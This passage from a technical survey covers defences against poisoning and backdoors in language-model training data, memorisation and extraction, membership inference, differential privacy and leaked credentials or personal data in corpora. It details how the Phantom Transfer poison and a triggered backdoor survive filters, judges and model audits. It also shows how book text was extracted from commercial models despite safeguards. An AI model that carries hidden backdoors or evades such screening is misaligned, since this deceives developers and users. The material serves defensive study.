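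Paraphrasing changes the text instead of removing it. Another model rewrites every document in new words, which should destroy a trigger that depends on an exact string. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite pages containing four kinds of poison, one paragraph at a time:

| Poison | What they looked for afterwards | Documents where it survived |
|---|---|---|
| Garbled answers after a trigger | Trigger and garbled text | 1.2% |
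| Questions repeated after a trigger | Word-for-word repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | Trigger | 6.7% |
| Praise for one company over its rival | The claim | 65.3% |

The harmful answers survived paraphrasing in 70% of documents, but without the trigger, a model trained on them no longer learns a backdoor. Paraphrasing therefore works well against rare strings but poorly against false claims, which a faithful paraphrase should keep. It also adds the rewriting model's errors, and perhaps its hidden traits, to the corpus.

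Tracing starts from the trained model. For each training example, the developer estimates how it changed the parameters and whether that change made a suspicious behaviour more likely. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) uses this method on models that summarise text. It assumes that poisoned examples have an unusually strong influence on the model, which is plausible when a few hundred examples plant a backdoor by themselves, but less so when thousands each contribute a little. Someone also has to notice the behaviour first, so tracing is more useful for investigating a known fault than for screening.

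### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose a corpus has 260 million documents and 250 of them are poisoned. At 1,000 tokens per document, that is as much text as Souly and colleagues' largest model trained on. A filter catches 60% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones:

250 × 0.4 = 100 poisoned documents left

260,000,000 × 0.01 = 2.6 million clean documents discarded

Only about one in 17,000 of the flagged documents is poisoned (150 of 2,600,150). Reviewing them all by hand is impractical for most developers, because at a minute per document it would take about 22 years of full-time work. Most can tolerate losing 1% of a corpus, provided the losses don't fall mainly on one group or subject. In practice, the software deletes the flagged documents without anyone finding out whether there was an attack.

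The 100 remaining documents would have been too few for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor, but 100 isn't a safe limit for every attack. Their language-switching attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo needed only 50 to 90 fine-tuning examples, and *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) cites earlier work in which fewer than 100 poisoned samples made a model's outputs worse.

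The attacker also chooses how much to plant. Someone who expects the filter to catch 60% can plant 625 documents to get 250 through. This filter makes the attack 2.5 times as much work, while one that caught 99% would make it 100 times as much. A second filter helps if it catches different documents, but two filters that both look for odd text will miss the same poisoned text that reads fluently.

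### Checking a sample by hand

Reading a random sample is a sensible way to check the general quality of a corpus, but it is almost useless for finding a few hundred documents among millions. If a reviewer draws 4,000 documents from the same corpus, the chance that any of them is poisoned is about

4,000 × 250 ÷ 260,000,000 = 0.0038, or 0.4%

A reviewer would have to read about 720,000 randomly chosen documents to have an even chance of coming across a poisoned one, which is six years of work at a minute per document. The reviewer would also have to recognise that the document was poisoned.

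The figure of 4,000 comes from a Chinese national standard for generative-AI services, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. Its main text requires companies to filter all training data and to check a sample from every source, both before and after collecting the data. If more than 5% of a source's content is illegal or "unhealthy", the company must not use it. An appendix of reference methods gives two tests for the filtered data:

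| Test | Minimum sample | Share that must pass |
|---|---|---|
| People check items by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% |
| Software checks items with keywords or classifiers | 10% of the data | 98% |

These tests are for common problems. The standard's list of prohibited content includes incitement against the state, discrimination and breaches of copyright. If 4% of a corpus were bad, a sample of 4,000 would usually estimate that share to within about 0.6 percentage points.

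A corpus with 250 poisoned documents would easily pass both tests. The software test would cover 26 million documents, about 25 of them poisoned. Even if it detected all 25, the pass rate would be 99.9999%. The standard separately requires companies to inspect their models regularly for backdoors. *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says it is unclear how far Chinese companies will follow the standards as they rush to develop new models.

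Banerjee and Aarne point out that sampling gets harder as datasets grow. Sampling each source separately partly avoids this. In the hill-farming forum from the second section, a stranger wrote 331 of the 400,600 posts. A random sample of 4,000 posts would include about three of them, with a 4% chance of missing them all. These odds are a good reason to spend reviewers' time on small sources that outsiders can write to.

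### Poison that survives screening

In *Phantom Transfer* (February 2026, later revised), Draganov, Dur and colleagues tried to make poisoned text that a defender can't filter out even when they know exactly how the attacker made it. The attack adapts subliminal learning to work with ordinary questions and answers.

The researchers took 52,000 everyday requests from Alpaca, a public fine-tuning set, and had a teacher model answer them. A system prompt told the teacher to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and each request asked for the shortest possible answer. The researchers discarded every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the target. They also had a judge model score each answer three times for signs of affection for the target, and kept it only if every score was zero. The remaining data looked like examples for teaching a model to answer briefly. For example,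 when asked to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit, the pro-UK teacher answered "59°".

The targets were the UK, Catholicism, Ronald Reagan and Stalin. The main student models were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B. After training each student, the team asked it 50 questions, such as which country was its favourite. On average, the students named the target in 51% of answers when Gemma-3 was the teacher and 37% when GPT-4.1 was the teacher. The GPT-4.1 average was lower partly because its pro-Stalin data had almost no effect. Students trained on clean data named the targets less than 1% of the time. Unlike the number sequences used by Cloud and colleagues, this training data passed the trait between models from different developers.

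The team tried eleven defences on the data from Gemma-3, although one of them was only a control that removed a random 10% of the examples. They tested six, including the control, on all four students and all four targets:

| Defence | Average success of the attack |
|---|---|
| Random 10% removed | 56% |
| Word frequency, compared with ordinary Alpaca data | 52% |
| Word frequency, compared with a clean version of the same data | 53% |
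| Judge that had to work out the attack | 53% |
| Judge that knew the attack | 48% |
| Every answer paraphrased | 36% |

Removing examples at random can't have strengthened the attack from 51% to 56%, so differences of about five points are probably due to chance. Only paraphrasing clearly weakened the attack, and the students still named the target more than a third of the time. The attack may survive because the preference affects what an answer mentions as well as its exact words, but nobody has identified the features responsible.

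One judge was given a description of the attack's method, target and teacher, plus a list of signs to look for. It flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned examples, depending on the target. One of the pro-UK answers it flagged was a list of party supplies that included "bin liners", which the paraphrasing model changed to "trash bags". A judge without this information flagged at most 1.2% of the poisoned examples, but 7.8% of a clean set.

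Four of the other defences looked for unusual embeddings. The team tested these only on GPT-4.1 Mini, where the attack still succeeded between 30% and 82% of the time. The last defence was a classifier trained on poisoned examples for the same four targets, and no real defender would have those examples. It had to sort examples into five classes and was right 30% to 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Filtering with it stopped the pro-Stalin attack completely, but the other three attacks still succeeded 34% to 56% of the time.

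Word counting and the judge each caught every example of an older backdoor that relied on a fixed nonsense word, so the screens themselves were not badly made. In another test, a judge that knew the attack caught all 1,035 examples that hid answers to multiple-choice questions in the names of flowers, and it flagged none of 1,035 clean examples. That judge was GPT-5. The judge used against Phantom Transfer was the smaller GPT-5.1-mini, so a stronger one might do better there.

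In other ways, the experiment made the defender's task hard. Every example in the main training sets was poisoned, so a screen that removed 6% left a set that was still entirely poisoned. A developer would face this only if an attacker supplied the whole set. Draganov and colleagues also did not test whether people reading the data would notice anything.

The attack works better for some targets than for others. The team tried it with 30 public figures on three sizes of Gemma-3. In the largest model, which has 27 billion parameters, the attack raised the rate at which the model named the target by at least ten percentage points for 11 of the 30. The rate rose by 54 points for Neil Armstrong and not at all for Pablo Picasso. The effect was more common in the larger models than in the smallest.

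### Why share mattered more than count

For Phantom Transfer, the share of poisoned examples in the training data mattered more than their number. Gemma-3's responses favored Catholicism about as strongly after training on 2,000 poisoned examples mixed with 3,000 clean ones as after training on 4,000 mixed with 6,000, a 40% share in both cases.

Souly and colleagues found the opposite in both pretraining and fine-tuning, so the stage of training probably doesn't explain the difference. The triggers in their backdoors are a more likely explanation, because clean text rarely contains them. The main version of Phantom Transfer has no trigger, and its clean examples are short answers to the same kind of everyday request as the poisoned ones, written by a teacher without the preference. Each clean example can therefore pull the student back towards neutral answers.

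There is little evidence for a general rule. Draganov and colleagues varied the size of the set by a factor of two, while Souly and colleagues varied theirs by a factor of 100. The shares of poisoned examples were also far larger than an attacker could reach in a web crawl, and nobody has shown what a few hundred such examples would do in pretraining.

If the explanation is right, adding trusted clean data should weaken this attack, although it may only hide a backdoor that has a trigger, not remove it. The strength of the attack also depends on the kind of request. Training on 5,000 poisoned answers to very open-ended requests, such as to tell a story, made Gemma-3 name Catholicism more than 50% of the time, compared with less than 20% for 5,000 answers to moderately open-ended requests. A developer who can check only part of a fine-tuning set should start with answers to the most open-ended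 requests.

### Audits that sometimes caught it

Draganov and colleagues also questioned the finished models. The simplest method worked best: they asked each model directly about topics such as its favourite thing and its loyalties, and GPT-5 judged whether something was off. GPT-5 flagged a problem in every evaluation of models with the pro-Reagan preference, compared with 30% for an unpoisoned Gemma-3. It was much worse at identifying the problem. Its explanations mentioned Reagan in 40% of evaluations for GPT-4.1, 30% for Gemma-3 and none for the other two student models.

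The team also wrote the first words of the model's answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and let the model continue. This raised suspicion in 60% of evaluations for the poisoned Gemma-3 and 100% for the poisoned OLMo-2, against 40% for the unpoisoned model. Petri, a tool that uses one AI model to question another, barely distinguished the poisoned models from the clean one.

A version with a trigger was much harder to find. The team trained models to prefer Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Reagan, using 25,000 poisoned examples and 25,000 clean ones. This backdoor survived paraphrasing and the judge that knew the attack. Direct questioning raised suspicion in 80% of evaluations for Gemma-3 but in 20% or fewer for the other three students, compared with 10% for the unpoisoned model. GPT-5 did not mention Reagan or Catholicism in any of the direct-questioning or continuation tests. An auditor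 who asks about religion without mentioning Reagan is unlikely to activate the backdoor.

### Letting separately trained models vote

A developer can also limit the damage from poisoned text without finding it. Ghitu and Wicker divide the training data into separate slices, train one model on each slice, and have the models vote on every token of an answer. Each poisoned document is in only one slice, so it can corrupt at most one model.

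Suppose the winning token leads the runner-up by some number of votes. In the worst case, one corrupted model moves its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by two. If k documents are poisoned, the lead shrinks by at most 2k, so the result is certain to stand if

lead ≥ 2k + 1

For 250 poisoned documents, the winner must lead by at least 501 votes. This requires at least 501 models, and if there are only 501, they must all agree. With 1,000 models, at least 751 would have to choose the winner if all the others chose the same alternative.

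Ghitu and Wicker tested this on an agent that chooses which software tool to use. They split 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 slices and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each. For the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to make the agent call a different valid tool. This guarantee doesn't mean the agent's choice is correct. The agent chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the same model without fine-tuning.

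The main drawback is slowness. On a single graphics processor, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running the models in parallel would remove the delay but need far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers of each model made answers about six times faster, but reduced accuracy to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 examples.

Longer answers are harder to protect because each token depends on the ones before it. In a test of preference tuning with 20 models, a token needed a lead of at least 19 votes to withstand nine changes to the data. With simple voting, the first token had that lead for 10% to 46% of prompts, depending on the model. On average, the guarantee covered half a token or less of the answer.

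Voting did much better against an attack than these guarantees suggest. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, the attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against a single model, but never more than 5.7% against the 20 voting models. One possible reason is that each slice had the same share of poisoned examples as the full set, but only a twentieth as many of them. Ghitu and Wicker still list backdoors with triggers among the problems their method does not solve.

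Pretraining this way would give the developer hundreds of weak models instead of one good one. Splitting Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens into 501 slices would leave about 12 billion for each model, which is what Souly and colleagues used for their smallest model, with 600 million parameters. Voting is therefore practical only for fine-tuning, where every copy starts from the same pretrained model. If that model already has a backdoor, all the copies may vote for the attacker's output.

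### Which screens are worth their cost

Word counts and perplexity checks take little compute, so they are worth running on the whole corpus. They stop people who make no effort to hide their poison, such as vandals, activists handing out junk text and anyone copying a published attack that relies on a nonsense word. A careful attacker will test the poison against similar checks first. When Graf and colleagues had a model repeatedly rewrite planted comments using feedback from public filters, the comments did not survive significantly more often. This is only mildly reassuring, because those filters mostly removed pages for reasons other than the comments. Banerjee and Aarne imagine spies who steal an AI company's filtering code and design poison to get past it. A developer who publishes a corpus may therefore want to keep the details of its poison filters private.

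A judge takes too much compute to run on most of a web crawl, but it is practical for a fine-tuning set, which is far smaller. Paraphrasing makes most sense for comments and other text that strangers can add to a page, where a hidden trigger is a real possibility and the exact wording rarely matters.

None of these screens is reliable against a skilled supplier who writes an entire fine-tuning set. Provenance records and tests of the trained model are more useful against that attacker. Voting is worth the extra work for a narrow task with short answers where a wrong answer would do serious damage, such as an agent choosing whether to send a payment.

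## Estimating and limiting what a model memorises

Screening never catches everything, so a developer also has to estimate how much of the remaining text a model could reveal. A model has memorised a passage when its parameters store enough of it to make that passage unusually probable. Extracting a passage means getting the model to output it, which is possible only if the model has memorised it. A model can also memorise passages that nobody manages to extract.

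### Completing a passage from its opening

The usual test gives the model the opening of a training passage and checks whether it writes the rest. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a string s as extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contains some k-token string p followed directly by s, and the model outputs s when prompted with p under greedy decoding, which chooses the most probable token at each step. If the corpus contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model continues "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context. Researchers normally take 100 tokens, supply the first 50 and look for an exact copy of the last 50.

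Shorter endings are unreliable evidence of memorisation because a good model can often guess them. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles dated after the training data ends. Any newer passage that the model completes is a false positive.

| Length of the ending | Training passages completed | False-positive rate |
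|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

At ten tokens, false positives could account for about a quarter of the apparent memorisation. At 50 tokens, the model completed only one newer passage, which turned out to contain text from its training data.

Greedy decoding can also miss memorised text. Chatbots usually pick tokens partly at random, so the chance of a whole passage is the product of the chances of its tokens. If each token has a 90% chance, a 50-token ending has only a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰). In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) report that Llama 1 13B had a 14% chance of producing the exact ending of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, although its greedy answer was slightly different. The chance was at least 36% if near-exact copies also counted.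 For OLMo 2 32B, counting them raised the share of Wikipedia passages that could be extracted from 1.42% to 2.57%.

A passage can be far more probable than chance and still never appear in a model's output in practice. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues counted a passage from *The Da Vinci Code* as memorised if Llama 3.1 70B found it more probable than any passage in a newer novel by the same author. By that standard, it had memorised 68.5% of the book, but only 12.3% was likely to appear in its output within 100,000 tries. Generating the least probable of the memorised passages would take several times the age of the universe at a thousand tries a second. The 12.3% figure is the better guide to what users could obtain, but the 68.5% figure may matter more in a dispute over whether the model itself contains a copy.

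### Why models memorise

Repetition is the simplest cause, as with the Orsley ferry in the first section.

Models also memorise details that appear only once in their training data, and Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that an accurate model sometimes has to. Suppose a corpus gives the market days of thousands of villages, each in a single sentence. Nothing else in the corpus predicts that a particular village holds its market on Thursdays, so the model can only memorise it. Some of these villages will come up again after training and others never will, but a single mention doesn't show which. The model therefore has to store the useless facts along with the useful ones, and it may store a phone number too, because a phone number looks much like any other rare fact.

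Feldman proved a theorem about datasets with a long tail, meaning many kinds of example that are each rare. In one calculation with 50,000 examples, about 17% were the only one of their kind. A learner that failed to fit those examples would have an error rate about seven percentage points above the best achievable rate of 15%.

The theorem covers labels, such as the species of bird in a photo. A model can learn a village's market day without storing the exact sentence that states it. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), experiments on images and language support the theory, but it is unclear how far it extends to more typical datasets. If Feldman is right, any method that limits memorisation will most damage a model's knowledge of rare subjects and small groups.

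No model has room for its whole corpus, but it can still memorise personal details because they take so few bits. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites an estimate that GPT-type models can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold about 25 billion bits, or 0.004 bits for each token of Olmo 3's pretraining text. A random nine-digit number takes about 30 bits, so the model would have room for about 840 million of them.

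### Size, repetition and prompt length

In 2022, Carlini and colleagues measured what makes text easier to extract from GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. They oversampled repeated text in their main sample, so the percentages they reported show trends, not the share of the corpus that a model had memorised.

A model ten times larger completed 19 percentage points more of the passages. To check whether larger models were just better at guessing, the team gave the same passages to GPT-2, which had trained on different data. It completed about 6%, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

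The share of passages that the model completed also rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of repetitions, in passages that appeared between 2 and 900 times. It rose with prompt length too. The largest model completed 33% of passages after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450, so a tester who uses only short prompts will miss much of what the model has memorised.

### What newer models reproduce

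A model can memorise some books far more than others, which an average rate doesn't show. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of pirated books. Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of random passages from the collection, yet it had memorised nearly all of *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Given the first few words of the Harry Potter book, it generated a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages.

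Model size predicts memorisation less well here than it did within the GPT-Neo family. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 49% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 4% for DeepSeek V1 67B and 6% for Qwen 2.5 72B. Prompt length still mattered a great deal. The share of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* extractable from Llama rose from about 12.5% with 50 tokens of context to nearly 80% with 800. These high figures are not lucky guesses, because the Llama models could not complete passages from books published after their training, apart from copyright notices and well-known quotations.

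Commercial models have safeguards against reproducing books, but these did not always work. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. The table shows how much of the same Harry Potter book they recovered from each model in its best run, counting only long stretches of nearly exact text.

| Model | Share of the book recovered |
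|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

These figures can't be used to rank the models by memorisation, because the team used different settings for each. GPT-4.1 also refused to continue after the first chapter, so it may have memorised much more than 4%. The book is an extreme case too, as most experiments across the eleven in-copyright books the team tried recovered 10% or less. The four companies have since released new models, which may memorise more or less.

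Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, reported that fine-tuning made GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduce up to 85–90% of the text of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, disputes that figure. It includes matches as short as five words, pooled from 100 outputs for every excerpt, and a phrase that short, such as "two cups on the table", could come from any novel. The prompts were also detailed summaries that could give away the original wording, and the study did not test books the models had never seen for comparison. Cooper co-wrote both of the other book studies and so has a stake in how researchers measure extraction, but the objections are sound.

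The same study found single exact passages of more than 460 words, which Cooper accepts as real extraction. Earlier work had shown that fine-tuning can bring out text that a model memorised in pretraining. A developer who lets customers fine-tune a model should therefore repeat the extraction tests on a fine-tuned copy.

### Planted strings and exposure

Completion tests need known training passages, and they give only a yes or no for each one. A developer can get a finer measurement by planting a canary, a random string that serves no other purpose, and looking for it after training. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced a measure called exposure for this. The tester lists every string that the developer could have planted, sorts the list from most to least probable according to the model, and finds the rank of the real one:

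exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank of the planted string)

The team planted "The random number is 281265017" in a small set of financial news and trained a model on it. There are a billion possible nine-digit numbers, and the planted one ranked first:

log₂(1,000,000,000) − log₂(1) = 29.9 − 0 ≈ 30 bits

Each bit of exposure halves the part of the list an attacker would have to search. At 10 bits, the string is in the top thousandth. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (Jagielski, 2023) points out that if the model has memorised nothing, the string will on average be halfway down the list, which gives an exposure of about 1.

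A greedy completion test would have missed this canary, because the model's most probable first digit was 0, not 2. Researchers still plant codes for this reason. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) compares the probability of the real code with the probabilities of other codes to detect memorisation too slight to appear in the model's output.

Scoring a billion strings is slow, but a random sample gives a rough estimate. If the planted string is more probable than each of 1,000 random alternatives, its exposure is probably 10 or more.

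Results from one model don't carry over to another. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails. A canary planted 10,000 times among a billion sequences reached an exposure of only 10, but a translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs completely memorised its canary after four copies. Two models with nearly the same accuracy could also differ widely in exposure, so a developer may be able to reduce memorisation without making the model less accurate. Stopping training before the model began to overfit did not prevent memorisation.

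*Hubble* (2025) describes a set of models built to study memorisation in pretraining. Its main experiment compares models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens, with and without planted text. The two corpus sizes let researchers measure dilution, where models memorise a text less when it is part of a larger corpus.

### Telling whether a text was in the corpus

Membership inference is the attempt to work out whether a particular text was in a model's training data. It can be a privacy breach in itself, for example if the corpus came from a clinic's patients. The simplest method measures the model's loss on the text, since a model usually predicts text it trained on slightly better than other text. Researchers score these methods by AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random training text as more likely to be training data than a random text from outside the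 training set. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

Membership inference attacks perform poorly on large language models. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five methods on models with up to 12 billion parameters. In most subject areas, none scored above 0.6. One reason is that a model usually trains on each text only about once, among billions of others. Another is that the line between text inside and outside the corpus is blurry, since about a third of the seven-word sequences in Wikipedia articles outside the corpus also appeared somewhere inside it.

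Earlier studies had reported scores of about 0.8, but many took their training texts from before a model's cut-off date and their non-training texts from after it. A method can do well on that comparison by detecting how recent a text is.

A stronger method trains many comparison models, some with the text and some without. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 to see whether the weak results came from weak methods. On normally trained models of up to a billion parameters, the method scored between 0.55 and 0.70. That is better than guessing but would be weak evidence against a developer, and no developer could afford to repeat the process for a frontier model. The scores also didn't correlate with whether text could be extracted from the model, so a low score doesn't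 show that a model has memorised nothing.

Researchers still disagree about how to test whether a text was in a model's training data. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) argues for a much simpler method based on overlapping phrases. In *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs*, Baidoo and Diboo (2026) object to AUC because an average can hide a few texts whose presence in the training data is completely exposed.

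*Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that some researchers now test whether a whole dataset was in the corpus, which combines the weak signals from single texts. If scores follow a bell curve, an AUC of 0.55 means that training texts score on average about 0.18 standard deviations higher than other texts. The average of 1,000 independent texts has a standard error of 0.032 standard deviations (1 ÷ √1,000), so the same difference would be between five and six standard errors. A publisher with 1,000 articles could therefore detect their use in training when a writer with one article could not, provided that the comparison texts match in date and style.

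### Removing duplicates

Repetition makes text easier to extract, so removing duplicates is one of the easiest ways to reduce memorisation. Most developers already do it to save computation. In the GPT-Neo experiments, Carlini and colleagues found that models rarely, but sometimes, reproduced text that appeared only a few times in the training data. Duan and colleagues found that membership inference worked less well on models trained on a corpus without duplicates.

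Hayes and colleagues trained one small model for one pass over a full dataset and another for two passes over half of it, so that both processed the same number of tokens. The AUC was 0.620 for the first model and 0.744 for the second. Part of the difference may be due to the smaller variety of text rather than the repetition.

Removing duplicate documents doesn't remove strings that are repeated across different documents. Suppose a member of the hill-farming forum signs every post with a phone number and has written 900 posts. The posts all differ, so they all stay in, and the model trains on the number 900 times. A developer should also search for long strings that appear in many different documents. Some developers then reintroduce repetition by repeatedly sampling text they value, as the Olmo 3 team did with code, but they should not do this with sensitive sources.

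### Differential privacy

Removing duplicates makes memorisation less likely but guarantees nothing about any particular text. Differential privacy does give a guarantee, by limiting how much any one training record can change the trained model. Let M be a training method that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are the same except that one contains an extra record. The method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible trained models,

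Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. A small ε means training on either dataset gives nearly the same distribution of models, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. The limit also applies to anything an attacker does with the finished model.

With ε = 2, the factor is e² ≈ 7.4. Suppose an attacker has one guess at a random nine-digit number that appears in a single record. The guess has a one-in-a-billion chance of being right if that record is left out of the training data, and at most about a 7.4-in-a-billion chance, plus δ, if it is included. The protection against membership inference is weaker. An attacker who starts with even odds that a record was in the corpus could in the worst case reach odds of 7.4 to 1, or a probability of 88%.

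The usual training method, called DP-SGD, changes each training step:

1. Work out separately how each example in the batch would change the parameters.
2. Clip each of these changes, so that any change larger than a fixed limit shrinks to that limit.
3. Add up the clipped changes and add random noise in proportion to the limit.
4. Divide by the batch size and update the model.

Clipping affects rare text most, because text that the model predicts poorly produces the largest changes. If the limit is 1, a single example can contribute at most 1 to the total, and the noise helps to hide it. If 10,000 examples push the model in the same direction, they can contribute up to 10,000, which stands out clearly from the noise. The model can therefore still learn grammar and common facts, but it will struggle to learn anything that only one document contains.

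### VaultGemma

Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model that was the largest open model trained from the start with differential privacy when it was released. Google trained it on the same 13-trillion-token dataset as Gemma 2. Its guarantee is ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Each of the 100,000 training steps used about 518,000 sequences, with noise 0.61 times the clipping limit. That is not enough noise to hide a contribution at the full limit, so the guarantee also relies on choosing each batch at random. Each of the roughly 12.7 billion sequences had about a one in 25,000 chance of being in a given step.

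To test the result, the team gave the model 50-token openings from about a million training passages. It reproduced none of the continuations, either exactly or with up to 10% of the text changed. Every earlier and later Gemma model in the comparison had memorised some text.

The cost was a much less capable model:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
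| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Social situations (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The team compares VaultGemma's usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Gemma 3 has a newer design and training recipe, so differential privacy may not explain the whole gap between it and VaultGemma. The largest drop was in trivia, as expected from Feldman's argument, since many trivia answers are rare facts.

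The guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to a whole document or person. A long document fills several sequences, and one person's posts may be spread over thousands. Google also sampled some documents up to seven times and treated each copy as a separate record. For text in k sequences, the guaranteed factor grows to e^(2k), which is about 400 for three sequences and more than a billion for eleven. At eleven, the guarantee no longer rules out a correct guess of a nine-digit number. It would not usefully limit the risk to the phone number in 900 forum posts, or rule out a backdoor from 250 poisoned documents. The model may still resist both in practice, but this can only be established by testing it.

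A developer can use differential privacy for fine-tuning alone, which makes sense when the fine-tuning set is the sensitive part of the training data. The VaultGemma team warns that calling such a model private would be misleading, because the guarantee does not cover anything the model memorised in pretraining.

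## Removing personal data, passwords and hazardous knowledge

Removing sensitive text before training is the most direct protection, because a model can't memorise a phone number that isn't in its corpus. How well this works depends on how much of that text the developer can find. The developer also has to make different decisions about personal data, credentials such as passwords and access keys, and knowledge that could help someone cause mass harm.

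Personal data is information about an identifiable person. A lot of it belongs in a corpus, since a useful model should be able to answer questions such as who wrote *Beloved* or who runs the country. To decide what to keep, the developer has to consider who the person is and why somebody published the information. The developer should remove every working credential, because credentials add nothing useful to a model. Hazardous knowledge has to be removed by subject, since deleting one paper achieves little if fifty others give the same facts. The developer has to remove enough to stop the model from learning the subject, and accept that it will also be less capable in neighbouring subjects.

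### Working keys in Common Crawl

Truffle Security, which makes a scanner for leaked credentials, searched the 2.67 billion pages in the December 2024 release of Common Crawl. For each string that looked like a key, the scanner tried to log in to the matching service, and the company counted only those that worked. *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) reports that the company found 11,908 live keys and passwords on 2.76 million pages, or about 0.1% of the release.

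Leon's title overstates the finding, because Truffle Security searched a public archive that many developers use, not DeepSeek's own corpus. The scan also covered each page's raw code, and many of the keys were in scripts that visitors never see. Developers usually reduce pages to plain text, so fewer keys would probably reach a finished corpus. But the count excludes expired keys and types the scanner doesn't recognise.

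How often a key is repeated may matter more than how many keys there are, since models memorise repeated text much more readily. Of the live keys, 63% appeared on more than one page. One key, for a service called WalkScore, appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains.

Public code is another large source of leaked secrets. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cites the security company GitGuardian, which detected 23.8 million secrets in code uploaded to public GitHub repositories in 2024. Of the 69.6 million repositories scanned, 4.61% contained at least one secret. GitGuardian's count is not comparable with Truffle Security's, because detecting a key doesn't show that it worked.

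People also paste keys into chatbots, so training data taken from conversations can contain them. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) describes a search of users' prompts in a collection of coding chats for strings shaped like keys. The researchers used a classifier to separate real keys from placeholders such as "insert_your_key", then read the conversations. Of the 209 they read, 111 contained real keys. They could not publish a list because some of the keys still worked.

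### Personal data in CommonPool

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful recent audit of personal data. It examines CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion captioned images drawn from Common Crawl. People use CommonPool to train image models, but the audit's methods would also work on a text corpus.

In April 2025 the team tried to download a random 0.1% of the list, or 12.8 million samples, but about a fifth were no longer online. They used software to extract any text from the images, then searched that text and the captions for personal details with Microsoft's Presidio tool. Presidio often mistook random strings for identity numbers, so the team used it only to choose what to inspect by hand. They found credit cards with their security codes, passports, driving licences and children's birth certificates.

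They counted résumés most thoroughly:

| Stage of the check | Images left |
|---|---|
| Text includes a word such as "resume" or "cover letter" | 3,770 |
| Image is still online | 3,634 |
| Document is legible and not obviously fake | 805 |
| At least three details match a real person's profile or news coverage | 168 |

The sample was a thousandth of the list, so 168 résumés suggest about 168,000 in total. A count of 168 has a standard error of about 13 (√168). Hong and colleagues made several estimates, so they widened the margin and put the total between 136,000 and 200,000. This range is probably too low, because the search missed résumés without the keywords and the last check rejected anyone with no public profile.

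CommonPool's makers tried to protect privacy by blurring faces, but Hong and colleagues estimate that the blurring tool missed at least 100 million faces.

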